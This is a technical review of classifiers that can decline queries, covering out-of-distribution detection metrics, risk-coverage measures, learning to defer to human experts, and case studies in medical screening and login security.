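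A limit on the overall error rate can also hide a high error rate on a rare class, such as patients with a serious disease. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, therefore set a separate limit for each of two classes and decline as few queries as possible within those limits. Their method learns one region of inputs for each class and declines a query that falls in both. By convention, it may assign the first class's label to a query that falls in neither region, although a novel input could easily fall there. The conformal method of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues would instead decline a query when neither label fits.

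## Measuring a classifier that may decline

A classifier with a reject option can fail by mislabelling a familiar query, by answering an OOD query, or by declining a familiar query that it would have labelled correctly. The usual measures differ in which of these failures they count.

| Measure | Wrong labels on familiar queries | Familiar queries declined | OOD queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
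| AUROC for OOD detection | Ignored | Averaged over all thresholds | Averaged over all thresholds |
| Missed alarm rate at a 5% false alarm rate | Ignored | Fixed at 5% | Measured |
| Risk-coverage curve on familiar data | Measured | Measured, as lost coverage | Ignored |
| OSCR curve | Measured | Depends on the definition | Measured |

### AUROC and fixed error rates

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and suit different users. Suppose one detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with the average for foreign items two standard deviations above the average for familiar insects. Another detector scores every pebble and leaf above every insect, but its scores don't separate unfamiliar insects from familiar ones. If pebbles and leaves make up 84% of the foreign items, both detectors have an AUROC of 0.92.

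At a false alarm rate of 5%, the bell-curve detector misses 36% of foreign items and the pebble detector misses 15%. But if the designer needs to catch 95% of foreign items, the bell-curve detector declines 36% of familiar insects and the pebble detector declines 69%. Dietterich considers the false alarm rate at a 95% detection rate the most relevant figure for AI safety. Many papers on neural networks instead report the missed alarm rate at a 5% false alarm rate. Papers may call either rate the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate".

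These measures also don't depend on how common OOD queries are. At a 5% false alarm rate, foreign items make up 28% of what the bell-curve detector accepts if half of all items are foreign, but only 0.4% if 1% are. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on the share of foreign items, but it uses the share in the test data. Franc and colleagues avoided share-dependent measures in their experiments because OOD images were unrealistically common in their test collections, making up more than half of some.

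### A risk-coverage curve from ten predictions

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk, the error rate among answered queries, changes as the system answers more of them. To draw one, an analyst sorts labelled test predictions from most to least trusted by score and calculates the selective risk after each one. In this example, a classifier gets seven of ten predictions right, and the wrong ones rank third, seventh and ninth.

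| Predictions answered | Latest answer | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | Right | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | Right | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | Right | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | Wrong | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | Right | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | Wrong | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | Right | 30% | 30% |

A user who can tolerate a 20% error rate could let the classifier answer six of the ten queries. Declining only the least trusted prediction slightly raises the error rate on the answered queries, because that prediction was correct.

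The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risk column, which is 0.212 here. Lower is better. A perfect ordering would put the three wrong answers last and give an area of 0.065, so the rest of the area comes from ordering mistakes. Rabanser (2025) studies this kind of gap in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* and explains why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Rescaling the scores to match true frequencies without changing their order would leave the table above unchanged.

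### One measure for four research fields

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued that research on misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and predictive uncertainty estimation addressed the same problem with incompatible tests. Each field had its own measures and baselines, so researchers rarely compared methods from different fields.

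Some of the tests could also reward a method for damaging the classifier. Researchers in misclassification detection used AUROC to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. For the ten predictions above, the AUROC is 0.62. Suppose a new training method makes the tenth prediction wrong too. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, but the AUROC rises to 0.79 because the score already ranked that prediction as the least likely to be right. AURC gets slightly worse, as it should, rising from 0.212 to 0.222.

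Jaeger and colleagues therefore proposed AURC as the main measure for all four fields. Their one change for tests with novel classes was to leave out misclassified images from familiar classes, because including them would make the result partly reflect how well a score catches ordinary errors.

They also tested a wider range of changes than earlier work on detecting failures. Some test images showed new varieties of known classes, such as animal breeds absent from the training data. Others had one of 15 types of corruption, at five levels of severity. Novel classes came from other collections or from the same collection, with 40% of its classes held out of training. Scoring each image by its highest softmax probability was the simplest method and performed best overall.

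That result was a useful warning about the methods of the time, but it depends on AURC, a measure that three of the paper's four authors later helped to criticise. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. When predictions are ranked from most to least confident, a wrong answer in first place raises the selective risk at every step, by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. Among ten predictions, it adds 0.293 to the area, while a wrong answer in last place adds only 0.01.

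Another system might also get three of ten predictions wrong, those ranked first, ninth and tenth by confidence. It would separate right from wrong answers slightly better than the system in the table, with an AUROC of 0.67 instead of 0.62. But its AURC would be much worse, at 0.324 instead of 0.212, because its most confident prediction is wrong.

The proposed replacement uses Traub and colleagues' generalized risk (the last column of the table), which divides the number of wrong answers by all queries instead of only the answered ones. The AUGRC averages this over every possible threshold, giving the mean share of all queries that become undetected errors. It is 0.14 for the original system and 0.13 for the other one, so it ranks the two orderings the same way the AUROC does. Swapping a wrong answer with the right answer just above or below it changes the AUGRC by 0.01 wherever they are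 in the list.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six data sets. The earlier finding about softmax is therefore stronger evidence that researchers had not compared elaborate methods properly than that softmax is the best score.

Some users should still care a lot about confident mistakes. If a clinic plans to automate only the 20% of cases with the most trusted predictions, a wrong answer ranked first matters far more than one ranked ninth. But that clinic would learn more from the selective risk at 20% coverage than from the area under either curve. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for such uses, for example telling a patient how reliable an accepted diagnosis is, and AUGRC for comparing methods in general.

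### OSCR and its two definitions

The Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) curve was designed for tests that include novel classes. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) plots the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly against the missed alarm rate. A system loses credit for mislabelling or declining a familiar input.

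Franc and colleagues describe the vertical axis differently, as accuracy on only the familiar inputs that the system accepts. If a system accepts 60 of 100 familiar inputs and labels 57 of them correctly, its rate is 57% under the first definition and 95% under the second. They object that OSCR ignores how many familiar inputs a system declines, but this objection applies only to the second definition. A reader has to check which definition each paper uses before comparing figures across papers.

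Another problem with the area under the curve is that it can cover different ranges for different methods. Some networks give so many inputs a probability of 1, to within the computer's precision, that no threshold produces a low missed alarm rate, so their curves stop early. Instead of the area, Bisgin and colleagues report the rate at fixed missed alarm rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%.

AUROC can hide problems, as one experiment shows. Researchers trained an ordinary network to tell dog breeds apart, then tested it with unfamiliar images of devices, vehicles and food.

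| Score | AUROC | Correct at 0.1% missed alarms | Correct at 1% | Correct at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.969 | 14% | 50% | 66% |
| OpenMax | 0.920 | 28% | 55% | 62% |

The maximum logit has a clearly higher AUROC, but a user who can accept only one unfamiliar image in a thousand would get twice as many correct answers with OpenMax. At a missed alarm rate of 10%, the maximum logit is better.

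### How measures can reverse a ranking

Franc and colleagues built an artificial example in which the popular measures favour the wrong rules. Each input is a single number. Familiar inputs belong to three overlapping classes, which follow bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. OOD inputs make up a quarter of all queries and follow a much narrower bell curve, also centred on 3.

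All four rules in the example use the same classifier, the best possible one for these classes. They differ only in how they combine r, the classifier's expected error, with g, the ratio of OOD to familiar density from the optimal rule. Each rule must accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The table gives the error rate on accepted familiar inputs under these limits.

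| Rule | Score | Error rate | AUROC | OSCR area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best OOD detector | g | 15.7% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Fixed combination | r + 0.2 × g | 14.3% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Best error detector | r | Cannot meet the limits | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Tuned combination | r + μ × g | 13.3% | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Among the three rules that use a fixed score, the best OOD detector has the highest AUROC but a higher error rate than the fixed combination. The best error detector has the highest OSCR area but can't meet the limits, because it accepts at most 58% of familiar inputs when missed alarms are kept at 20%.

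The position of the OOD inputs explains both failures. They lie in the middle of the third class, where the classifier assigns one label a high probability, so the error detector tends to accept them. The OOD detector declines inputs near 3, including many that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and accepts inputs where the classes overlap and errors are common. The tuned combination can decline some OOD inputs and some inputs from the overlapping regions.

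The example shows that neither AUROC nor OSCR is enough to identify the best rule for a given set of limits. It doesn't establish that combining scores will help much in practice, because the tuned combination was bound to do at least as well as the others, as in the earlier test on photographs, and here it also used the exact values of r and g.

Franc and colleagues recommend reporting the error rate on accepted familiar inputs at stated limits on false and missed alarms, and marking any method that can't meet those limits. The designer must choose achievable limits, and the ranking of methods may depend on that choice. This seems reasonable, since a designer has to choose a threshold before deployment anyway.

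The same conflict appears with real images. Franc and colleagues showed unfamiliar images of letters to a classifier of handwritten digits. Of the six individual scores they tested, ViM had the highest AUROC, at 0.983, and the maximum class probability had the lowest, at 0.936. But at the same limits on false and missed alarms, the classifier mislabelled 0.19% of the digits it accepted with ViM and 0.014% with the class probability. Both error rates are tiny, so a user whose images include many letters might still prefer ViM.

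### Another data set or held-out classes

The choice of test images can matter as much as the choice of measure. Images from another data set are usually easier to detect than classes held out from the same data set, as in the earlier comparison of clothing and missing digits. They are also usually less like the images a deployed system will receive.

A detector may achieve a high AUROC just by detecting a change of background. Suppose BugID's training photographs all have a white background, and the OOD photographs come from a laboratory that uses dark trays. A detector that measured only average brightness would have an AUROC near 1, but it would be useless for finding an unfamiliar stonefly on a white tray.

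Testing on a separate data set is popular partly because it is convenient. Dietterich notes that a researcher can download a trained network, apply a new score and test it on the separate data set. Holding out classes instead requires training a new network without them. He considers a separate data set realistic mainly when the method of collecting images changes, for example because of a new camera. In that case, a test with dark trays would be informative if it also included known insects on dark trays. Otherwise, the researcher could not tell whether the detector responds to the insect or to the tray.

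Some held-out classes are also harder to detect than others. When Bisgin and colleagues gave their dog classifier other four-legged animals instead of devices, vehicles and food, the AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 0.969 to 0.860. All the images came from ImageNet, so the main difference was how closely the unfamiliar classes resembled dogs. Researchers who hold out random classes from a small collection often get known and unknown classes that look quite different, which makes the test easier than it appears.

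In their hardest test, Bisgin and colleagues chose known and unknown classes from the same broad groups, and none of the methods did much better than the plain softmax score. The maximum logit had a higher AUROC than softmax (0.836 compared with 0.801), but at a missed alarm rate of 10% it gave slightly fewer correct answers (52% compared with 54%).

A test can also overstate performance if it reuses classes from training. In the same hard test, Bisgin and colleagues trained a network with a form of outlier exposure, using some additional classes as outliers. The AUROC of the softmax score rose from 0.736 to 0.912 on new images from those outlier classes, but only from 0.801 to 0.834 on classes absent from training.

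A good test of BugID would hold out whole taxa, including close relatives of the known ones, and report results for the held-out insects separately from results for debris, since the overall detection rate depends on the proportion of each.

### What benchmark rankings can tell a designer

Shared benchmarks such as OpenOOD, which provides standard image collections and implementations of many methods, make comparisons easier to repeat, but the best method can still depend on the metric. When Franc and colleagues ran tests with OpenOOD's data and code, the individual score with the highest AUROC was never the one with the highest OSCR area.

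The ranking also changed with the source of OOD images. ViM had the highest AUROC of the six individual scores when the digit classifier received letters, but the lowest when it received pictures of clothing or small colour photographs. Its AUROC was 0.860 for the colour photographs, which look nothing like digits, while the other five scores all reached at least 0.976. Averaging AUROC over several image collections would hide this weakness.

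More recent results still depend on the OOD collection. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza et al., 2026) introduced CreDRO, an ensemble whose networks place different emphasis on difficult examples during training. One network might train on the hardest half of each batch, another on the hardest three quarters and another on the whole batch. The anomaly score is the spread of their predicted probabilities.

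With 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CreDRO had an AUROC of 0.974 for house numbers and 0.925 for CIFAR-100, which has different classes but images closer in style to CIFAR-10's. An ordinary ensemble of the same size reached 0.948 and 0.906. CreDRO did best on all five OOD collections, but the comparison covered only ensembles and related methods, so it doesn't show whether CreDRO would beat a distance score on a large pretrained network. Such a score might also take much less compute to run.

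### When declining makes the answers worse

A score can do well on such benchmarks and still lead a classifier to decline the wrong queries. Wang and colleagues tested three ensembles on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of breast lymph nodes from five Dutch medical centres. The task was to decide whether each small image contained tumour tissue. The training images came from three centres that used the same make of scanner. The roughly 256,000 test images came from the other two centres, which used two other makes.

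Each ensemble gave a range of probabilities that an image showed a tumour, and the system declined the images with the widest ranges first. If wider ranges indicate a higher chance of error, accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the system declines more. This worked best with CreDRO. With CreDE, an older method whose networks each predict a lower and an upper probability, accuracy fell instead.

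The arithmetic of this failure is simple. Let e be the classifier's error rate on all queries, e_d its error rate on the declined ones and c the coverage. Then

selective risk = [e − (1 − c) × e_d] / c.

Declining lowers the error rate on the remaining images only if e_d, the classifier's error rate on the declined images, is greater than e, its error rate on all images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of all images, and the system declines 20% of them. If the classifier is wrong on only 2% of the declined images, the error rate on the rest rises to 12%. Declining images at random would leave it at 10%. A pathologist would also have to examine the declined images, nearly all of which the classifier would have labelled correctly.

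Wang and colleagues found that CreDE tended to be overconfident and did poorly at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. One possible reason is that an unfamiliar scanner can lead all the networks to the same wrong answer, which would make the range of probabilities narrow.

A good AUROC on ordinary OOD benchmarks of photographs clearly did not guarantee that CreDE would find errors in tissue images. With five networks trained on CIFAR-10, CreDE had a higher AUROC than an ordinary ensemble on all five OOD collections, with values between 0.88 and 0.94. The tissue experiment is not exactly comparable, because it used different networks and measured the width of the range differently.

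To make harm easier to see, Wang and colleagues also report accuracy relative to a system that never declines. If A₀ is the accuracy with no queries declined and A is the accuracy on the queries that remain, the relative gain is

(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is 1 if the remaining answers are all correct, 0 if declining leaves accuracy unchanged, and negative if declining lowers it. For the ten predictions above, declining the last one lowers accuracy from 70% to 67%, a relative gain of −0.11.

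A curve drawn from familiar validation images may not reveal the problem. In the Camelyon17 experiment, the validation images came from the same three centres as the training images, so none came from the new scanners. Before relying on such a system, a hospital should have experts label a random sample of its own images, then compare the classifier's error rate on the images the system would decline with its error rate on the rest. If the declined images have the lower error rate, the hospital should use a different score, because adjusting the threshold would not correct how the score ranks the images.

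## Passing declined queries to human experts

When a gate declines a query, a human expert has to handle it. Familiar queries usually far outnumber out-of-distribution ones, so the experts' workload depends mainly on the false alarm rate, the fraction of familiar queries the gate declines.

### How the false alarm rate sets the workload

Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 are OOD, and its gate catches 95% of the OOD queries at a false alarm rate of 30%. The gate then declines 95 OOD queries and 2,970 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so people have to review 3,065 queries, of which 3.1% are OOD. If the false alarm rate is 3% and the gate still misses five OOD queries, the queue shrinks to 392 queries, of which 24% are OOD. At two minutes per review, the first queue takes about 102 hours and the second about 13.

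A designer usually can't lower the false alarm rate this much without missing more OOD queries, so the size of the review team often determines the threshold. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju et al., 2026) gives a simple formula for the threshold, τ. If a team can review k of the N items that arrive each day, τ is the score that a fraction k/N of recent items exceeded. With 10,000 queries a day and time to review 200, τ is the 98th percentile of recent scores.

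The table shows this for the bell-curve detector from the previous section, whose scores for OOD items average two standard deviations above those for familiar items.

| Reviews per 10,000 queries | OOD queries caught, out of 100 | OOD share of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44 | 22% |
| 500 | 62 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 8% |
| 3,670 | 95 | 3% |

A fixed review capacity is a problem when OOD queries suddenly become more common. If their number rises from 100 to 1,000, a team that can still review only 200 queries has to raise τ, which lowers the OOD detection rate from 44% to 18%. If the team keeps τ unchanged, the detection rate stays at 44% but the queue grows to about 580.

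Estimates of the work saved also depend on how long each review takes. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that removes empty photographs from the output of automatic wildlife cameras and sends people the 1% with the least certain predictions. They estimate that the system reduces a month's work from 302 hours to about three. The larger figure assumes ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs. But they also say an easy photograph takes about one second, in which case checking everything would take about 33 hours.

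### Rejection and learning to defer

Chow's rule and anomaly gates decline a query when the classifier seems unreliable, regardless of who will handle it instead. Learning to defer compares the classifier with a particular expert on the same input. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, puts both approaches in one family because in each, either the machine or the person decides alone.

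The standard formulation comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Let h(x) be the classifier's label, m the expert's label and y the true one. The system learns both h and a rule for when to defer, so as to minimize

P(the system answers and h(x) ≠ y) + P(the system defers and m ≠ y).

At a single input, answering has an expected loss of one minus the top class probability, and deferring has an expected loss of one minus the expert's chance of being right. The best rule is therefore to defer when

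P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ p(k | x).

If consulting the expert also carries a fee c, the designer subtracts c from the left-hand side. If every deferral incurs the same loss regardless of the expert's answer, the problem becomes ordinary rejection.

Chow's rule and the deferral rule can disagree in both directions. Suppose Chow's rule has a cut-off of 0.9. If the classifier's top probability is 0.7 and the expert is right 60% of the time on such inputs, the classifier declines under Chow's rule but answers under the deferral rule, because the expert would do worse. If the top probability is 0.95 and the expert is right 99% of the time, the classifier answers under Chow's rule but defers under the deferral rule, unless the fee is more than 0.04.

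To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add one output to the network, for "defer", and apply softmax to all the outputs. Writing s for the resulting shares, the loss on a training example is

−log s(true class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer).

This is the usual training loss for a classifier, except that when the expert was right, the network can lower its loss by raising either the true class or "defer". The best possible network's output for each class is that class's probability divided by one plus the expert's chance of being right, and its output for "defer" is the expert's chance divided by the same sum. If the top class has a probability of 0.7 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.37 for the class and 0.47 for "defer", so the system defers, as the rule requires.

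Training a simple classifier together with the deferral rule lets it specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with a linear classifier, two groups of inputs, and an expert who labels the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained by itself has to fit both groups and fits neither well, while one trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and separate the classes in the smaller group well.

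This formulation assumes that the expert's accuracy on a given input never changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops that assumption, using a network that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when the expert's accuracy falls. The network was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. However, the experts in these tests were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real annotators.

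### Why a learned deferral rule can fail on OOD inputs

A deferral rule needs two estimates, the classifier's chance of being right and the expert's, and it learns both from past cases. For an input unlike those cases, no data supports either estimate. If an insect belongs to a novel species, the system should defer to anyone with some chance of recognising it. But "defer" is an output of the same network. Far from the training data, one output tends to grow larger than the rest, as Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, and that output may not be "defer". The rule can also miss a novel species whose features match those of a known one.

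In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They used about 101,000 photographs of the retina, some 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease. One of the learned methods came from *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022). In its original test on chest X-rays, that method deferred 36% of patients, while an earlier method had to defer 69% to reach the same diagnostic performance.

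On the retinal photographs, that method learned a shortcut. It deferred mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier had labelled them correctly. When Wundram and Baumgartner added random noise to the test images, the method did worse at every deferral rate, because it kept deferring images that the classifier got right. The other learned method was so sensitive to its settings that lowering the cost of deferral sometimes reduced the number of deferrals.

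The best uncertainty method, SWAG, records how a network's weights vary during training, draws ten slightly different networks from that range, and defers when their outputs disagree. It still worked on noisy images. Another popular method, which switches off random parts of the network, reduced accuracy even on familiar images. The study therefore supports some uncertainty methods over two learned ones, but on only one data set. The study also didn't model the expert, since both learned methods gave deferral a fixed penalty. On photographs from a different camera, none of the classifiers was accurate enough for a meaningful test of deferral.

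Rules learned from past mistakes have a similar weakness outside medicine. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) trained models to recognise the film ratings that a recommendation system had predicted badly. The models' AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.61–0.62 after three kinds of shift. Doku recommends a measure of uncertainty instead, but one such measure, the number of past observations, did no better than random abstention when tastes changed over time.

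The method by Mou and colleagues doesn't solve this problem either, because it allows the expert to change but assumes that the classification task stays the same. A reasonable safeguard is to put an anomaly gate in front of the deferral rule, so that the rule only handles queries similar to those it was trained on. The gate can still miss some anomalous queries, and the designer still has to find out whether the expert can handle the ones it declines.

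### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

Deferral is already routine in content moderation. Mozannar and Sontag describe how Facebook and other platforms let an algorithm remove obvious violations and send the rest to human moderators. CoDoC, the best-documented medical system, has been tested extensively, but only on past data. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the medical settings it explored as hypothetical.

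Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed CoDoC to work with a diagnostic model that a hospital can't alter. It takes only that model's confidence score and works as follows:

1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.
2. Estimate how often the clinician and the model are right at each score, smoothing over nearby scores because confirmed cases of disease are rare.
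3. Defer at the scores where the clinician has the advantage, given a chosen balance between missed disease and false positives.

The smoothing matters because the British training set for this step contained only 243 cancers among 12,169 cases. With so few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs look equally good on the training cases, but some do badly on new ones.

The table gives results at one setting for each of three data sets. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. The tuberculosis row is for one of five commercial models.

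| Data | CoDoC, sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, Britain | 71.0% / 95.1% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| Breast, New York | 96.7% / 90.9% | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis, Bangladesh | 89.2% / 67.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% |

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. At another setting, CoDoC found as many cancers as the two readers, with 25% fewer false positives, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

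At the setting in the table, specificity is one percentage point lower than the readers', which means about 250 more false positives among these women, alongside about 14 more cancers found. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this specificity as no worse than the readers', but their test allowed a loss of up to five points. A screening programme might accept this trade-off, but it should be aware of the extra false positives.

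In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models. Dvijotham and colleagues show that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly with the other two. A later system for grading liver scarring had more to gain from combining radiologists with a model, because the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early disease. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, combining the two reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

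CoDoC uses only the confidence score, so it does not perform novelty rejection. A hospital that expects unfamiliar images would need to add an anomaly score.

### Sending security alerts to analysts

The login-monitoring design by Ghantasala and colleagues, who worked on it at the bank Wells Fargo, does include a test for unfamiliarity. An isolation forest first compares each user's logins with that user's recent behaviour and with that of similar users. A classifier then sorts the flagged activity into types of threat, or into an "expected" class for harmless oddities. The system accepts the classifier's label only if it passes two tests:

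- **Confidence:** the class probability is above a cut-off, which the designer sets separately for each class so that at least 90% of accepted labels are right.
- **Distance:** the average distance to the nearest training examples of that class is no greater than it was for 95% of held-out examples.

Activity that fails either test goes to an analyst as a possible new type of threat. Ghantasala and colleagues fully specify this system but don't present it as proven, and they report no deployment. They tried a reduced version on past login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with artificial attacks inserted. To test the reject option, they removed one category at a time from the training data and then gave the system 40 examples of it.

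| Category absent from training | Sent to an analyst | Dismissed as expected | Given another threat label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (probing many new machines) | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Brute force (many failed logins) | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Use of stolen credentials | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Misconfiguration | 8 | 7 | 25 |
| Slow, low-volume access | 1 | 33 | 6 |

The system relied almost entirely on the distance test to decline reconnaissance examples. With the confidence test alone, it sent only four of those 40 examples to an analyst. The procedure had set the confidence cut-offs to zero for the threat categories because the classifier already met the 90% target on familiar examples. Choosing a cut-off for accuracy on known classes therefore gave almost no protection against new ones.

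Results on real intrusions were worse. The records included a security exercise in which testers broke into the network, leaving traces in 60 "user-days", each covering one user's logins on one day. Limited to ten alerts a day, the isolation forest flagged seven of the 60. The classifier then labelled six of those as expected, so only one would have reached an analyst as a possible new threat. A simpler isolation forest that used only activity counts ranked the intrusions slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.73.

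### Whether declining is safe

Researchers often test reject options as if declining were harmless. Kawaguchi, Nakatani and Okada (2022), in *IDPS Signature Classification with a Reject Option*, built a classifier that rates the importance of patterns used to detect network attacks and leaves uncertain ones to experts. They count every declined item as correct when calculating accuracy, so a classifier that declined everything would score 100%.

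Real experts make mistakes, and a high false alarm rate gives them many more familiar queries to get wrong. In the queue of 3,065 queries, experts can prevent at most 95 errors on OOD inputs, but they also answer 2,970 familiar queries. If their error rate on those is 3.2 percentage points higher than the classifier's, the extra errors cancel the benefit. In the queue of 392 queries, their error rate would have to be 32 points higher to cancel it.

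Differences of a few points are quite plausible when people are tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They also found nine people in a simple image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the project's attention checks. If 31 of every 32 items in a queue are false alarms, reviewers may also come to assume that the next item is a false alarm.

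People may also struggle with the same inputs as the classifier. Bondi and colleagues asked 198 volunteers whether wildlife photographs that the system had deferred contained an animal. Without seeing the model's answer, the volunteers were right on 66% of the photographs that the model had labelled correctly, but on only 51% of those it had got wrong, which is about chance. The model was right on 58% of all deferred photographs. The volunteers' rates imply an accuracy of about 60% on the same mix, so deferring to them would have gained very little.

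Those photographs were deferred because the classifier was uncertain, often about a distant or camouflaged animal that anyone would struggle to see. Inputs declined for novelty can be easier for people. An entomologist may immediately recognise a species missing from BugID's training set, and any volunteer can recognise a pebble. But if a medical condition is so rare that the training data contain no example of it, most clinicians may never have seen it either. A designer should therefore measure the experts' accuracy on declined queries separately for each kind of input.

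If 3,065 queries arrive each day and the team can review 1,000, more than 10,000 are waiting after five days. That delay is acceptable for identifying insects in a jar but could harm a patient who is short of breath, so the system needs a safe default until an expert reviews the query. Ghantasala and colleagues handle this with a second, higher threshold, above which the system may act before an analyst has looked. They still recommend human approval for any action that would lock a user out.

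### How people respond when a model declines

Most simulations of deferral combine a model's past answers with decisions that experts made on their own. This assumes that experts decide the same way when they know a model has declined. Two experiments tested that assumption and got different results.

Bondi and colleagues showed each volunteer 80 deferred photographs, with one of four messages. Volunteers averaged 58.4% accuracy with no information about the model and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy. On photographs the model got wrong, volunteers who saw only its prediction were right 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

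In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of a model's predictions or a version that replaced the wrong ones, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

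The table covers only the conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or withheld. A false negative is a failure to give a treatment the patient needed.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed the extra false positives but not the extra false negatives. The clinicians left more patients untreated than they had without AI, even though each had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may still have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The second would explain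 the difference from the wildlife experiment, in which participants had only one question to answer about each photograph.

False negatives rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and two points among those who had, which suggests that training might help. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may account for part of the rise, although it wouldn't easily explain why false positives stayed level. They were also judging written cases, not patients on a ward.

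In both experiments the model declined because its answer was doubtful or wrong. Neither experiment tested a message such as "this image is unlike the training data", which gives the expert a different reason to be careful. A system with separate tests for ambiguity and novelty could easily report which test a query failed, and it is worth testing whether this information improves the expert's decision.

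### Extending the classifier with experts' labels

Each declined query that an expert labels can become a training example. In the design by Ghantasala and colleagues, analysts look for patterns among the declined alerts, name any new type of threat, and write a rule that labels similar activity. Applying these rules to past data produces more training examples, and the classifier is then retrained with the new class. The system leaves a flagged login out of its record of normal behaviour until an analyst has made a decision about it, so that an intruder's activity doesn't gradually come to look normal.

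A new class needs enough examples to be useful. When Ghantasala and colleagues trained their classifier on the three or four examples per category that the isolation forest had flagged, it either labelled everything as expected or rejected everything. With 40 per category, it labelled 87% of test cases correctly. Suppose 10 of the 100 OOD items in every 10,000 queries belong to a new species. A gate that catches 95% of them would have to process about 42,000 queries to collect 40 specimens. Experts would have to review about 12,900 of those queries at a false alarm rate of 30%, or about 1,650 at 3%.

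The labels are also a biased sample, because experts see only what the gate declines. If a new species varies in appearance, experts label only the specimens that don't resemble a known species. The retrained classifier may then recognise those specimens, which the gate was already catching, and continue to mislabel the rest. OOD items also make up 24% of the shorter queue in the example but only 1% of all queries, so a classifier trained on the queue alone would predict new classes far too often.

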